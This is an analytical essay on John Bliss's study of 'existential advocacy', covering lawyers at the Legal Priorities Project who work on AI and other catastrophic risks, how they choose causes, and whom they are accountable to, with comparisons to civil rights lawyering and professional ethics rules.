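# John Bliss on existential advocacy as a form of cause lawyering

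## Bliss's study and the tradition of cause lawyering

Existential advocacy is legal and policy work that aims to reduce the risk of human extinction, or of some other catastrophe from which humanity could never recover. John Bliss, a law professor at the University of Denver, coined the term for "Existential Advocacy," a 2024 article in the *Georgetown Journal of Legal Ethics*. He studied lawyers and policy advocates who worried most about artificial intelligence. They did not use the term and had no settled name for themselves. Bliss wanted to know how they could work for people who do not yet exist, against a catastrophe that may never come. Because there is "no time travel," as one advocate told him, future generations cannot complain, change the instructions or fire the lawyer, as an ordinary client can.

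These catastrophes are called existential risks, a term the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in 2002. It covers extinction and any other permanent loss of a worthwhile human future, such as a worldwide tyranny that nobody can ever overthrow. A war that killed a tenth of humanity would not be existential in this sense if the survivors could rebuild. The advocates' starting point at the time was *The Precipice* (2020), in which the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six. He put the risk from AI alone at one in ten, from engineered pandemics at one in thirty, and from nuclear war and climate change at one in a thousand each. Bliss warns that such figures are highly speculative and could be wrong by orders of magnitude in either direction.

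Bliss treats the lawyers he studies as, roughly, a subset of Effective Altruism, a philanthropic framework and community that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. In the 2000s and early 2010s, effective altruists focused mostly on global health and poverty. They later became concerned with animals, and then with people who will live in the distant future. The philosophical case for this last concern is longtermism, which holds that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority or, in its strong version, the most important one. Most of the people Bliss interviewed were unsure about the strong version or skeptical of it. They also had a simpler reason for their work, which was that an existential catastrophe would kill a great many people who are alive now.

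### Lawyers with a cause

On the standard view of the legal profession, the client chooses the aim and the lawyer pursues it zealously, whatever the lawyer thinks of it. Cause lawyers also have aims of their own. Bliss, who usually writes "social-change lawyering," uses Stuart Scheingold and Austin Sarat's definition of cause lawyers as those who work for causes and social movements out of "political or moral commitment." Cause lawyers often have clients too, and differ from other lawyers mostly in why they take a case and what they would count as winning it. If a school turns a child away because of race, an ordinary lawyer has done the job once the school lets the child in, but a cause lawyer may want a judgment that opens every school in the state and may regard a quick settlement as a missed chance.

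The lawyers of the American civil rights movement are the classic case of cause lawyering, and most research since has studied lawyers in progressive grassroots movements, where a community with a grievance uses the law to be heard and to seek a remedy. Some scholars have also studied lawyers for animals, the environment and conservative causes, which can have less grassroots involvement. Existential advocates are even further from the grassroots model. If their constituency is future generations, the people with the most at stake cannot march, vote or organize. Bliss nevertheless calls the group a "nascent" movement, partly because some of its members see themselves as continuing the civil rights tradition and partly because he wants to find out whether the lessons of that tradition apply to them.

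Those lessons mostly concern what Bliss labels efficacy, or whether legal work changes anything outside the courtroom, and accountability, or whom the lawyer answers to and who chooses the goals. Accountability has been contentious since at least 1976, when the legal scholar Derrick Bell argued that civil rights lawyers had put school integration ahead of what many Black families wanted.

On efficacy, the best-known complaint is that cause lawyers believe in a "myth of rights." The phrase is Scheingold's, and the political scientist Gerald Rosenberg made a related case in *The Hollow Hope*. The myth is the belief that once a court declares a right, social change will follow by itself. As Bliss retells the criticism, several things go wrong when lawyers act on this belief:

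- They put their effort into lawsuits and discourage organizing and lobbying, which might have achieved more.
- A victory in court can provoke opponents into organizing, and the backlash then eats into the gain.
- Lawyers prefer to work through institutions, and law itself leans on precedent, so a movement's demands tend to shrink into something a judge could grant.

Some critics concluded that lawyers should take a smaller part in leading movements. More recent researchers have found the critics' portrait of lawyers unfair. The law professor Alan Chen dismissed it in 2013 as "rights lawyer essentialism," a caricature of civil rights attorneys as elitists who care about little besides litigation. Scott Cummings has documented lawyers who practice integrated advocacy, coordinating their court cases with legislation and work on public opinion.

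Bliss found nearly the opposite of the myth among the existential advocates. One of them recalled that until very recently, lawyers in Effective Altruism had felt that "litigation is useless, law is useless." Law students who asked how to do good were told to take a high-paying job and donate the money. That attitude had softened by the time of the study, but much wariness remained, which seems healthy given the state of the law. Two researchers with the Legal Priorities Project (LPP), the nonprofit at the center of Bliss's fieldwork, counted eighty-one national constitutions that refer to future generations, but such a reference may do very little. Germany's Constitutional Court did cite a duty of care toward future generations when it ruled against a national climate law in 2021, but Bliss presents that decision as a striking example, not the norm. The advocates he interviewed were considering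 new rights for future people and kept reminding him that a right on paper might never be meaningfully enforced. So the oldest charge against cause lawyers, that they have an exaggerated faith in courts, largely doesn't apply to this group, though they could still be ineffective.

### Bliss and the Legal Priorities Project

Bliss, who has a law degree and a doctorate from Berkeley, began by studying lawyers' careers, tracing how idealistic law students drift away from public-interest work. He then studied lawyers inside social movements, including the early fair housing campaign of the NAACP, the American civil rights organization, and the first generation of animal rights lawyers. The animal rights study has grown into a book, *The Animal Lawyer*, which his co-author Marceau (2026) lists for publication by Oxford University Press in 2027. Since 2021 Bliss has concentrated on AI, both as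 a tool that is changing legal practice and as a danger for lawyers to help govern. He sat on the Colorado Senate's AI task force in 2024 and 2025.

LPP was small when Bliss encountered it. About a dozen people, trained in law on several continents, attended its all-hands meetings, nearly always by video. Bliss describes it as the only legal organization in the world focused on existential risk, and says students and a visiting professor at Harvard Law School founded it in 2020. Other accounts give earlier origins. The EA Forum's *Institute for Law and AI* entry traces the idea to an effective altruism group at the law school in 2018, while the organization itself, in LawAI's *Practical legal analysis for AI policy*, dates its roots to 2019, when Christoph Winter and Eric Martínez met at Harvard. These dates are compatible if the idea came first, then the founders' meeting, then the formal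 founding.

LPP's work changed quickly. In its first year the staff wrote a research agenda and recruited law students through summer fellowships. In the second they moved toward advising policymakers, with a focus on AI. While Bliss was observing them, they set up a team for impact litigation (lawsuits chosen for their wider effect) and hired a Costa Rican human rights attorney, a Dutch judge and an American public interest lawyer. That team later shifted toward guidance on proposed laws and regulations. Eventually LPP dropped its other subjects, which had ranged from pandemic preparedness to institutional design, and became the Institute for Law & AI, or LawAI. It now has hubs in Washington and in Cambridge, England, and separate teams for American law, European law and more speculative research. Its stated mission is to promote "security, welfare, and the rule of law," and the phrase "existential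 risk" does not appear in that statement. Bliss therefore describes an earlier and more openly philosophical organization than today's LawAI.

LawAI's *Prof John Bliss* page still lists Bliss as a senior research affiliate whose recent work includes the question of how lawyers can help govern the gravest risks from AI. His fullest treatment of that question will be a book on the global movement to reduce catastrophic AI risk, *Against Extinction: The Rising AI Safety Movement and the Future of Humanity*. The University of Denver Sturm College of Law's *John Bliss* profile lists it as forthcoming from Stanford University Press. He has also written a chapter, "From Fringe to Frontlines," for a forthcoming volume on social movements. Both titles suggest that he treats AI safety as a wider movement in which lawyers are one part. For now, the 2024 article is his main published account of the lawyers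 themselves.

### How Bliss studied the advocates

The core of the study is ethnography, in which a researcher joins a community and keeps detailed notes on how its members behave. For five months in 2021 and 2022, Bliss sat in on fifty-nine of LPP's online meetings. He also read internal documents, including plans and reports in which the staff debated their strategy. He conducted fifty-three interviews with LPP's staff, affiliates and summer fellows, and with legal and political advocates elsewhere. The interviewees worked full-time for eighteen organizations in total. He asked them first how they had become interested in existential risk, then about the culture of the groups they had worked in, and finally about legal strategy. He also asked the lawyers how being a lawyer fitted with being an activist. He attended more than twenty conferences and workshops and had hundreds of hours of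 informal conversation, which he does not quote but which shaped how he interpreted the other material. Bliss (2022), in the abstract of an early draft of *Existential advocacy*, described a year-long study, but it had lasted three years by the time it was published.

Like most ethnographers, Bliss sorted his notes by theme and built a theory from what recurred, rather than setting out to test a hypothesis. Ethnography is good at showing how a group reasons when it has a real decision to make. Bliss could watch LPP's members debate whether to comment on a United Nations declaration, for example, and note which considerations they raised and which they never mentioned. Interviews would have given him only their account of how they decide. Because he both observed and interviewed them, his claims about LPP's habits of thought deserve a fair amount of trust. For the other organizations, he depends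 much more on interviews and on what people said at public events.

The study could not have shown whether any of this work made a catastrophe less likely, because it did not measure risk before and after. Even the more modest claim that the advocates influenced policy is hard to check. Bliss writes that they took a leading role in many recent legal efforts on AI and future generations and that they advised national governments. But he had promised confidentiality and describes particular projects only where he had permission, so readers cannot tell which laws the advocates worked on or how much they changed them. He also tends to attribute opinions to "some," "several" or "most" participants, seldom with a count.

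Bliss's most systematic observation took place over five months straddling 2021 and 2022, so it must have ended by about the middle of 2022, before the release of ChatGPT and before prosecutors charged Sam Bankman-Fried, a major donor to the field, with fraud. Bliss kept attending LPP's meetings after that, and he discusses both events, but during those five months few outsiders had heard of the group and it was not yet under much pressure to defend itself.

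Bliss is open about having moved from observer to participant. After the formal fieldwork ended, he kept attending LPP's meetings and contributed to its strategy discussions, and he writes, "I generally agree with the notion that existential risk matters." He thinks the community is taking useful steps, though he wants it to become larger and more diverse. His curriculum vitae also lists a senior research fellowship at LPP in 2022–23, and a later version (Bliss 2026) dates his affiliation with LawAI from 2021, the year the fieldwork began. In the article he describes his involvement but gives neither title. A research professorship at the University of Denver funded the study.

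Bliss notes that ethnographers often become members of the groups they study, and he concedes that membership can bias a researcher toward a flattering account. He argues that the bias was smaller in his case because these advocates deliberately invite criticism. LPP's members urged him to be candid. He presented preliminary findings to them several times and invited participants to comment on a draft.

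I would not give that reply much weight, since the group's openness to criticism is one of Bliss's findings, and a sympathetic observer might overrate it. Subjects who read a draft are also more likely to catch errors they mind than errors that suit them. To his credit, Bliss reports evidence on the other side. One participant worried that the culture was "too nice" for people to disagree freely. Bliss also cites critics outside the group, including Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp in *Democratising Risk* (2021), for the view that researchers on existential risk do not welcome certain objections, such as objections to the priority they give AI. He gives more weight to his field notes, in which he repeatedly recorded that the advocates questioned their own assumptions far more than his academic colleagues did.

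## Bliss's case that the advocates' method is new

Bliss's main finding is that the existential advocates choose their work by a method that was new to cause lawyering. He calls it the priorities methodology, after the Legal Priorities Project. The advocates look for the cause where they expect to do the most good, then for the strategy that would best advance it. They took nearly all of this method from Effective Altruism.

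Lawyers usually come to a cause less deliberately. In the research Bliss summarizes, their identity, values and ideology draw them to an issue, and the available money and opportunities also play a part. Often a community is already demanding a remedy, and the lawyers turn that demand into a legal claim. Bliss accepts that lawyers have won great victories this way. But they might compare many possible lawsuits within a cause without ever having to ask whether they could do more good on another problem. If problems differ widely in how much harm they do and how easily anyone can reduce it, failing to ask could matter more than any mistake in court.

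### Choosing a cause

The advocates start from what effective altruists call cause neutrality, a willingness to work on any problem in the world. They still need moral premises to decide what counts as good. Many spoke of maximizing well-being, as utilitarians do, but most were unsure about ethics and reluctant to fully accept utilitarianism. Some described themselves as "2/3 utilitarian," the economist Tyler Cowen's half-serious phrase. The advocates also tried to give equal weight to all sentient beings, however distant in space or time.

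That last premise means that cause neutrality favors some moral views over others. Someone who thinks we owe more to our own community than to strangers would disagree with the advocates before comparing any causes. Anyone who counts future people equally will have a strong reason from the outset to prioritize problems that threaten all of them.

The advocates then compare causes by importance, neglect and tractability. Importance is how many people a problem affects, and how badly. Neglect matters because the first few people to work on a problem usually achieve more than the next few thousand. A problem is tractable if more work on it would help without doing comparable harm elsewhere. A supervolcano might be important and neglected, but it would be a poor choice for lawyers if they could do nothing useful about it.

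LPP applied this test to itself. Early in Bliss's study, its members favored working on engineered pandemics, which could kill enormous numbers of people and which governments were neglecting. They also had evidence that litigation could help, for instance against laboratories with unsafe practices. They considered AI highly important and neglected too, but less tractable. Later, when new openings for legal and political action on AI appeared, they shifted their attention to it. This shift didn't require them to think that AI had become more dangerous or pandemics less so, only that lawyers could now do more about AI. LPP worked through such decisions in long discussions, some of them at what it called "theory of change retreats," including a three-day retreat that Bliss attended.

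A group that merely followed donors or headlines might also have moved toward AI in those years. To show that LPP's reasoning came before its move, Bliss cites its internal documents, which readers can't inspect. They are decent evidence, since the staff wrote them for their own use.

### Working backward from the goal

Once they have a cause, the advocates write down their end goal and work backward, repeatedly asking what would have to be true first, until they reach something they could do this month. The technique, known as Theory of Change, comes from philanthropy and impact investing. At the top of LPP's map was a world in which "humanity's long-term potential is safeguarded," a goal that the staff admitted was "far too vague to guide our decision-making." One chain below it began, roughly, with the aim that policymakers know and value research on existential risk. To achieve that,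 LPP needed to build relationships with them and encourage its own affiliates to take policy jobs, which first required getting to know the organizations already doing policy work.

Planning in this order keeps lawyers from starting with what they are good at. A lawyer trained to litigate will tend to look for a suit to file, but after reading LPP's map from the top might conclude that the best next step is an introduction to a think tank. If a goal near the top changes, everything beneath it can change too.

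The advocates also compare each project with what would happen without it. An LPP report on litigation advised considering whether the legislature or the executive would eventually take up an issue anyway. If a legislature was going to adopt a safety rule in two years, a lawsuit that wins the same rule today gains two years of protection, which may be well worth having but is much less than the lawyers might claim.

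LPP's debate over the UN Declaration on Future Generations shows how far its members took this. They had a chance to comment on a declaration about the very cause their group was devoted to, and most advocacy groups would surely have started drafting. LPP's members instead discussed at length whether their comments would change anything and what else they could do with the time. Bliss does not report what they decided.

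Finally, the advocates are supposed to check their results and revise the plan. LPP's staff wanted "specific measures of performance" that would show where theory and practice differed, and researchers in the field were preparing an experiment on how judges might interpret arguments about existential risk. This is the weakest part of the method. One participant said that cutting the chance of an existential catastrophe from fifteen percent to ten would be a major win, but nobody could observe that change. The advocates can find out whether an official read their memo or whether a bill passed, but they have to infer any effect on the risk.

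Bliss has sometimes made the method sound better supported than this. In a January 2023 talk hosted by McGill EA x Law, an Effective Altruism group, he answered a question about imposing outside priorities on other countries. According to the group's summary, he said that most policies have no empirical backing, whereas Effective Altruism has specific metrics and goals that it has reason to think it can reach. This is a fair defense of a health charity, whose staff can count deaths, but a much weaker one of work on existential risk.

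### Two uses of the same hours

A made-up example shows what the method can do and how much it depends on guesswork. Suppose a small legal group has 300 spare staff hours, which it could use to comment on a UN declaration or to help legislators draft a safety-testing law for AI. Suppose also that the declaration, with the group's wording in it, would lower the chance of human extinction by one in a million, and the law would lower it by ten in a million. Counting only the roughly eight billion people alive today, a reduction of one in a million saves 8,000 lives on average.

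| | Comment on the declaration | Help draft the law |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success with the group's work | 60% | 5% |
| Chance of success without it | 55% | 4% |
| Difference the group makes | 5 points | 1 point |
| Average lives saved by a success | 8,000 | 80,000 |
| Average lives saved by the group's work | 400 | 800 |

A group should choose the law, which looks twice as good as the declaration once the group subtracts the lives likely to be saved anyway. If it only multiplied the chance of success by the lives at stake, it would credit itself with 4,800 lives for the declaration and 4,000 for the law, and choose the declaration. Most of those 4,800 lives depend on wording that was likely to be included without the group's work.

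But the case for the law depends on a single percentage point. If the group's help would raise the law's chances only from 4% to 4.2%, that work would save 160 lives on average, and the declaration would again be the better option. The two options are equal at 4.5%. No expert on legislatures can reliably tell a 5% chance from a 4.2% chance, so an honest group would have to call the choice a toss-up.

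The guesses about extinction are even less certain. If both reductions were a thousand times smaller, the declaration would save 0.4 lives on average and the law 0.8. At $50 an hour, the 300 hours cost $15,000. Effective altruists told Bliss that the best health charities can save a life for roughly $2,000 to $5,000, so the same money could save at least three people. In that case, the group should do neither project. Some of the advocates applied this comparison to their own work, noting that $5,000 spent on an event about future generations could have saved a child's life.

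Numbers like these are useful for catching large mistakes, such as taking credit for what was going to happen anyway, and for finding the guess on which a decision depends. They can't settle close calls. Deliberation also takes time. A dozen people who discuss the choice for two and a half hours use thirty hours, a tenth of the budget.

### The norms behind the method

When so much depends on guesses, people will be tempted to guess in favor of what they already want to do. Bliss thinks the advocates resisted this temptation better than he expected, and he credits four norms in their daily culture.

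The advocates made a practice of admitting uncertainty. They corrected colleagues who overstated their confidence, and one told Bliss that "anyone who comes across as overly certain will be greeted with suspicion." The habit made discussions wander, and another participant warned against changing direction every few weeks. The advocates found that policymakers disliked this way of talking, so they often dropped it when they needed to persuade someone.

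The advocates also preferred slow, deliberate reasoning to strong feeling, which they feared would pull them toward familiar problems. A participant who had worked in animal welfare recalled that advocates there would often "cry together" in meetings, which people working on existential risk seldom did. One said that you can't meet people who don't exist yet, or make a graphic documentary about them. Some regretted this "missing mood," and one kept donating to global poverty charities because that was where their heart was. The contrast is useful evidence because it comes from someone who had worked in both fields, though the difference in subject may explain it as well as the method does.

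Bliss calls the third norm "supportive dissent." LPP's weekly meetings opened with a round of achievements and gratitude, in which people talked about their health, their pets and, more than once, baking shows whose contestants were kind to one another. In the meetings Bliss observed, members also often proposed a round of counterarguments to whatever they had just been saying. Some participants thought the warmth made the criticism possible, because nobody needed to take an objection personally. That explanation seems plausible, at least for a group of about twelve.

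The advocates were also wary of belonging to a group. Even people with full-time jobs in the field hedged before calling themselves effective altruists or longtermists, because they feared that a strong shared identity would create pressure to conform. "We unite around our epistemic norms," one said, meaning their shared standards for forming beliefs. Bliss points out the contradiction in a group that bonds over its resistance to bonding. One participant missed the sense of belonging and of having a clear enemy that came with protest marches, but was grateful to have found people who cared about reasoning.

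### Which kinds of dissent

Cremer and Kemp could still be right that some objections are unwelcome. A member who argues that pandemics deserve more attention than AI is using the method as intended. Their complaint may apply instead to arguments that existential risk should not be a priority, or that expected impact is the wrong way to choose a cause. Some organizations in the field give prizes for the best criticism, but this doesn't answer the complaint, because the organizations also decide which criticisms are good.

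Bliss saw much that counts against the critics. He was struck by how often the advocates argued at length over whether existential risk matters, and how much. One researcher, hired by LPP to advance longtermism, saw looking for arguments against it as part of the job. Many participants disliked the community's habit of asking whether someone was "EA aligned," and two noted that in European languages "aligned" suggests marching in formation. Bliss had also expected a group so concerned with the right priorities to look down on people with different ones, but he rarely heard such contempt.

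These observations are good evidence that members could question the importance of existential risk, but weaker evidence that they could question the method, because Bliss gives no example of a member who rejected choosing causes by expected impact and persuaded the others to work differently. The closest example is a debate at LPP about whether to keep describing its culture as "rational," which some members thought might imply that other people were irrational. Even a group that welcomes objections will not hear those that occur only to outsiders, and Bliss acknowledges that the wider community is disproportionately white, male and educated at elite universities, which may make its members less sensitive to present suffering and more inclined to detached analysis.

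### How much of this is new

Bliss has good evidence that few public-interest lawyers plan this way. He cites a survey by Deborah Rhode, a law professor at Stanford, that found extensive formal decision-making at only 14% of public-interest law organizations. Rhode published it in *Public Interest Law* (2008), more than a decade before LPP existed. In *Public Interest Litigation*, Cummings and Rhode had also urged lawyers to think strategically about effectiveness and build proper systems of evaluation.

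Still, 14% is about one organization in seven, so formal planning can't be what makes the advocates new. Trowbridge's *Understanding the Litigation Priorities of Legal Impact Organizations* describes how three American LGBTQ legal groups choose their cases. Two of them had written criteria by the mid-1990s. Lambda Legal considered the precedent a case might set, its importance to lesbians and gay men, the likelihood of success, and the staff and money available. GLAD also asked whether there was an alternative to going to court. These criteria are close to importance, tractability and the comparison with other options. Trowbridge's *Art Not a Science* (2025) found that the same groups were also systematic about learning what people needed, using call centers, surveys and outreach. But they did all this to serve one community better. Cause neutrality obliges the existential advocates to ask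 whether their cause is the best one in the world to work on, which nobody at Lambda was supposed to ask about gay rights.

Trowbridge also found that written criteria constrained lawyers only loosely. Individual lawyers' interests influenced the choice of cases more than anything else, including donors. In the early 1990s Evan Wolfson, a lawyer at Lambda who had written a thesis on same-sex marriage, wanted to join a suit over marriage licenses in Hawaii. Lambda's legal director and executive director thought this premature, as did most of the LGBT lawyers who met regularly to plan strategy. Wolfson kept pressing until Lambda let him serve as co-counsel. In 2015 the Supreme Court recognized same-sex marriage nationwide.

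A group that ranked its options by expected impact would probably have turned Wolfson down as well, since its estimates would have come from the same experts. One success proves little, because plenty of stubborn lawyers bring cases that fail. But if experts' estimates are unreliable, a movement may do better when a few people ignore them. A method that has everyone work on the top-ranked option prevents this.

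Bliss also compares the advocates with a type of lawyer that Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, had imagined in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). Posner argued that the legal profession was failing to help prevent catastrophes because lawyers, unlike scientists, assume whatever helps the client and try to persuade others of it instead of testing whether it is true. He wanted law schools to recruit more science students and teach everyone some basic science, so that some lawyers would understand why even an unlikely harm deserves attention if it is large enough.

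Bliss uses the advocates to show that the kind of lawyer Posner described can exist, and their attitude to evidence does match Posner's description. But most of them learned that attitude from Effective Altruism and lack the scientific training Posner had in mind. A lawyer who reasons carefully about probabilities but knows little biology still has to rely on someone else for the probability of an engineered pandemic.

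Bliss places the advocates "squarely within" the tradition of cause lawyering, yet he calls it anomalous that they feel most accountable to a method. These claims are compatible because motive makes someone a cause lawyer, and wanting to do the most good is as much a moral commitment as wanting to end segregation. The advocates are unusual in what they would regard as disloyalty. If a civil rights lawyer quit to fight malaria because it kills more people, colleagues could fairly say that the lawyer had abandoned the cause. An existential advocate who gave up AI for equally good reasons would be following the method, and one participant told Bliss that anyone who proved AI was not a big risk "would be celebrated." Nobody in the study had tested that. LPP moved from one existential risk to another, and after it became LawAI it worked only on AI.

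## Whom the lawyer answers to: clients, future people and people alive now

The existential advocates' method helps them choose their work, but it gives nobody outside the group the power to stop them, which a lawyer's client usually has. The best argument for client-centered ethics comes from the American civil rights movement, whose lawyers had an excellent cause and real clients but still lost track of what many of those clients wanted.

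### Bell's two masters

Derrick Bell based this argument partly on his own mistakes. He worked on school desegregation for the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (LDF) from 1960 to 1966. In *Serving Two Masters*, Bell (1976) recalled a 1961 visit from a group of parents in Leake County, Mississippi. The school board had closed their Black elementary school, which the community helped maintain and used as a meeting place, and the parents wanted it reopened. Bell told them that LDF no longer tried to make segregated schools equal, but could probably help if they wanted to desegregate the whole system. The parents knew that few lawyers in the state would take their case, and none without a civil rights organization's money. They agreed to a desegregation suit. Bell believed he had given them the best advice available, but he later admitted that they had "not been exposed to an adversary discussion on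 the subject."

By the 1970s such disagreements were public. In Boston, Black community groups asked the plaintiffs' lawyers to emphasize better teaching and to bus fewer children into the poorest and most violent white districts. The lawyers listened respectfully, replied that precedent left them little choice, and proposed far more busing than the judge eventually approved. In Atlanta, the share of Black pupils rose from 32% in 1952 to 82% in 1974. Lawyers for the local NAACP branch there accepted limited pupil desegregation in return for senior jobs for Black administrators, including superintendent. Several thousand of the people they represented signed petitions supporting the deal. The national NAACP removed the branch president, and LDF lawyers appealed on behalf of local Black residents who opposed the settlement.

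Bell thought the lawyers believed in integration, as did their middle-class donors, and that they heard too little from anyone else. He did not accuse the lawyers of greed. He quoted the education scholar Ron Edmonds, who said that civil rights lawyers "answer to a miniscule constituency while serving a massive clientele." Edmonds used "constituency" to mean the allies the lawyers consulted, whereas Bliss uses it to mean the people a cause is meant to serve.

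The Supreme Court had considered this danger in *NAACP v. Button* (1963), when it protected the NAACP's lawsuits from a hostile Virginia law. The majority reasoned that lawyers with no money at stake would not desert their clients. Justice Harlan dissented, warning that a lawyer paid by an organization has divided loyalties. Bell distrusted Virginia's motives, but he thought Harlan's warning had proved correct. A lawyer's convictions can pull the lawyer away from a client just as a fee can, and the lawyer may find their influence harder to notice.

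The NAACP's general counsel, Nathaniel Jones, told Bell that it would be absurd to poll every Black person before filing a suit, and that his job was to seek what the Supreme Court's decisions required. Jones had a point, since Black Atlantans disagreed with one another and a constitutional right should not depend on a local majority. Bell was also a disappointed insider, and The New Republic's *For Whom the Bell Tolls* describes his overwhelming sense of failure as white families abandoned the public schools and then the cities. But the Leake County parents had come to Bell and told him what they wanted, so no poll was needed in their case.

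### What a lawyer owes a client

Bliss separates first-order duties, which lawyers owe to their clients, from second-order duties, which they owe to constituencies, causes and the public. He discusses duties to clients only briefly. The Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which the American Bar Association (ABA) writes and the states adopt with variations, set out these duties in detail. The advocates expected problems in meeting them, because a lawsuit designed for its distant effects might do little for the client or even work against the client's interests. In one report, LPP hoped to "avoid the type of victimization" that had occurred in some civil rights litigation.

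Suppose an AI product that sets medication doses injures Ana, and a nonprofit that works on existential risk pays her lawyer. Both want a public ruling that AI developers must pay for such harms, which they hope would make every developer more careful. Before trial, the company offers Ana $400,000 if she keeps the terms and the evidence secret. Her lawyer thinks she has a 30% chance of winning $1 million in court, which is worth $300,000 on average. On those numbers, Ana should probably accept. If the lawyer also counts everyone a precedent might protect, refusing could look much better.

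Ana decides whether to accept the offer, since under Rule 1.2, as quoted in the American Bar Association's *Variations of the ABA Model Rules of Professional Conduct* (2021), a lawyer "shall abide by a client's decision whether to settle a matter." Her lawyer must tell her about the offer promptly and give her an honest view of the odds. The lawyer may add that secrecy could leave other patients in danger, since the rules allow moral considerations in legal advice. Lawyers have more freedom over tactics. The State Bar of Michigan lists motions and witnesses among the choices a lawyer can usually make without the client's consent, so Ana's lawyer could frame her claim to invite a broad ruling, provided this didn't hurt her case.

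Other rules limit what the lawyer's commitments and the nonprofit's money can do:

- **Rule 1.7** covers conflicts of interest, including those that come from the lawyer's own commitments. If there is a significant risk that wanting a precedent will materially limit the work for Ana, the lawyer needs her informed consent in writing, and must also reasonably believe that she will still get competent and diligent representation.
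- **Rule 1.8(f)** allows the nonprofit to pay if Ana gives informed consent, her confidences stay protected and the nonprofit does not interfere with the lawyer's judgment.
- **Rule 6.4** allows the lawyer to help lead a law reform organization even if its reforms might hurt a client. If the lawyer takes part in a decision there and knows it could materially benefit a client, the lawyer must say so, but need not name the client.

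None of these rules lets the lawyer refuse the money on Ana's behalf. If they disagree fundamentally, either of them may end the relationship, according to the State Bar of Arizona's *ER 1.2 Scope of Representation*. Bell thought withdrawal offered little comfort to a client with nowhere else to go. A group that wants a precedent can choose its plaintiffs carefully. The NAACP told its branches to look for petitioners who would "go all the way," but a plaintiff who promises to do so can still change her mind when the offer arrives.

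If the client is an advocacy organization, most of this conflict disappears. The American Bar Association's *Model Rules of Professional Conduct* (2022) include a separate rule for organizations, under which the lawyer takes instructions from the organization's authorized leaders. If the organization has standing to sue, its leaders can turn down $400,000 to seek a precedent, and the lawyer can follow them in good conscience. Patients like Ana then have no say unless the organization gives them one.

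In policy work there is often no client. A researcher who sends a legislator an unsolicited memo on AI liability is not the legislator's lawyer, so Rule 1.2 does not apply, although a researcher who is a lawyer must still be honest. Client duties apply if the legislator's office hires the researcher as counsel. When LPP turned from litigation toward advice on proposed laws, it moved into work where client-centered ethics gives lawyers much less guidance. Nothing in Bliss's account suggests that this was the motive, but the move means that LPP's lawyers must rely mainly on second-order duties.

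The rules contain very little about those duties. Their preamble calls the lawyer a "public citizen having special responsibility for the quality of justice." *Understanding the Complex Loyalty of Lawyers* describes a long tradition of taking this idea seriously, along with legal doctrines that protect other people by limiting a lawyer's zeal for a client. Those doctrines can bar a lawyer from certain actions, but they don't specify which part of the public an advocate should serve.

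### What future people would want

Some LPP members denied that they "represent" future generations. They thought representation implied a fiduciary relationship, in which one person is bound to act for another, and that they could not have one with people who cannot communicate with them. They also said it is hard to know what future people will want, since human values have changed enormously over the centuries. A lawyer in medieval Europe trying to protect people today, for example, might have started by trying to preserve our religious orthodoxy.

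One of the advocates' answers was to protect basic needs, since future people will presumably want to survive and have a minimum of well-being, whatever else they care about. Another was to preserve "optionality" by avoiding irreversible changes that would leave future people with fewer choices. A permanent worldwide tyranny would threaten both basic needs and optionality, and advocates can oppose it without guessing future people's tastes or politics.

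The argument from basic needs gives less support for preventing extinction than for preventing a terrible future, because people who are never born have no needs. An advocate who says extinction would be bad for future people must also claim that failing to bring happy people into existence is a loss, and philosophers disagree about that. Advocates can avoid the dispute by pointing to the living people a catastrophe would kill, but then they are no longer relying on future generations.

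Optionality can also support both sides of a policy dispute. Suppose governments could prevent an AI catastrophe only by monitoring every large computer in the world. The monitoring might keep humanity's future open, but it might also create a surveillance system that later generations couldn't dismantle. Optionality still gives advocates a reason not to write their own ideals permanently into law, but they can't use it to decide how much freedom or money people should give up today.

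### Accountability with nobody to enforce it

Bliss suggested several names for LPP's kind of accountability at one of its meetings. The members thought one of them, "first-principle accountability," left out their methods for maximizing impact. They also disliked "astronomical value accountability," which refers to the perhaps ten quadrillion people who could live in the future, partly because it implied strong longtermism. Bliss thinks "future generation accountability" might be more accurate, but it leaves out people alive now.

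One member proposed "internal accountability" for the advocates. With external accountability, "you have direct feedback from living constituencies," but future people can't give feedback. This member thought the advocates must therefore find accountability in the integrity of their moral reasoning and their commitment to maximizing impact.

Integrity is valuable, but it does not give anybody else the power to demand an explanation and act on a bad one, as accountability usually does. Clients have that power. *Refusing to Settle* (2012) lists professional discipline, motions to disqualify a lawyer and malpractice suits among the ways to enforce ethics rules. LPP's members could sincerely examine their reasoning every week and still repeat the same mistake, with nobody in a position to correct them. Some participants saw this danger and worried that answering only to future people would let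 them apply their method in self-interested ways. They therefore also asked what the same money could do for people alive now, which is a good habit but one they can drop at any time.

Someone other than the beneficiary can enforce a duty. For example, courts supervise trustees whose beneficiaries include unborn children, and a judge can appoint someone to argue for those children. The philosopher William MacAskill, whom Bliss cites, suggests that people today can act as trustees for future generations. But while a court can remove a bad trustee, no court reviews whether LPP has correctly judged what future people need from AI policy. The outsiders with the most influence over such a group are probably its donors and the officials it hopes to persuade. Edmonds would have asked how far these outsiders set its goals. Bliss does not examine this, which is a gap in a study of accountability.

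Lawyers also work for young children and animals, neither of whom can instruct them, but future people are in a worse position than both.

| | Young children | Animals | Future people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone see how they are faring? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Who can speak for them now? | Usually a parent or guardian | Owners and advocates, who may disagree | Self-appointed advocates and, in a few places, public officials |
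| Can they complain later? | Yes, as adults | No | Mostly after the advocate is dead |

Under the Model Rules, a lawyer whose client has diminished capacity, as a child may, must keep the relationship as normal as possible. If the client faces substantial harm, the lawyer may sometimes ask a court to appoint a guardian. A child may also grow up and point out the lawyer's mistakes. An animal can't do this, but anyone can check whether a hen has room to spread its wings. Existential advocates get neither kind of correction, so they have good reason to want living people to check their work. That doesn't make it wrong to work for future people, who would otherwise have even fewer defenders.

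### People alive now

The advocates disagreed about how much to defer to living people. One said that following the values of "present humans" might be "almost irresponsible," because people are biased against unlikely risks and distant generations. Another argued that democracy is too narrow because it accounts only for people alive now. Most participants, however, thought they should also be accountable to living people.

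The argument from bias is risky for any lawyer. People do neglect unlikely disasters, and a lawyer should sometimes tell them so, but an advocate who attributes all disagreement to bias can no longer learn from it. Bell's colleagues could have dismissed the Boston parents in the same way, as too worried about next year's schooling to see the importance of integration.

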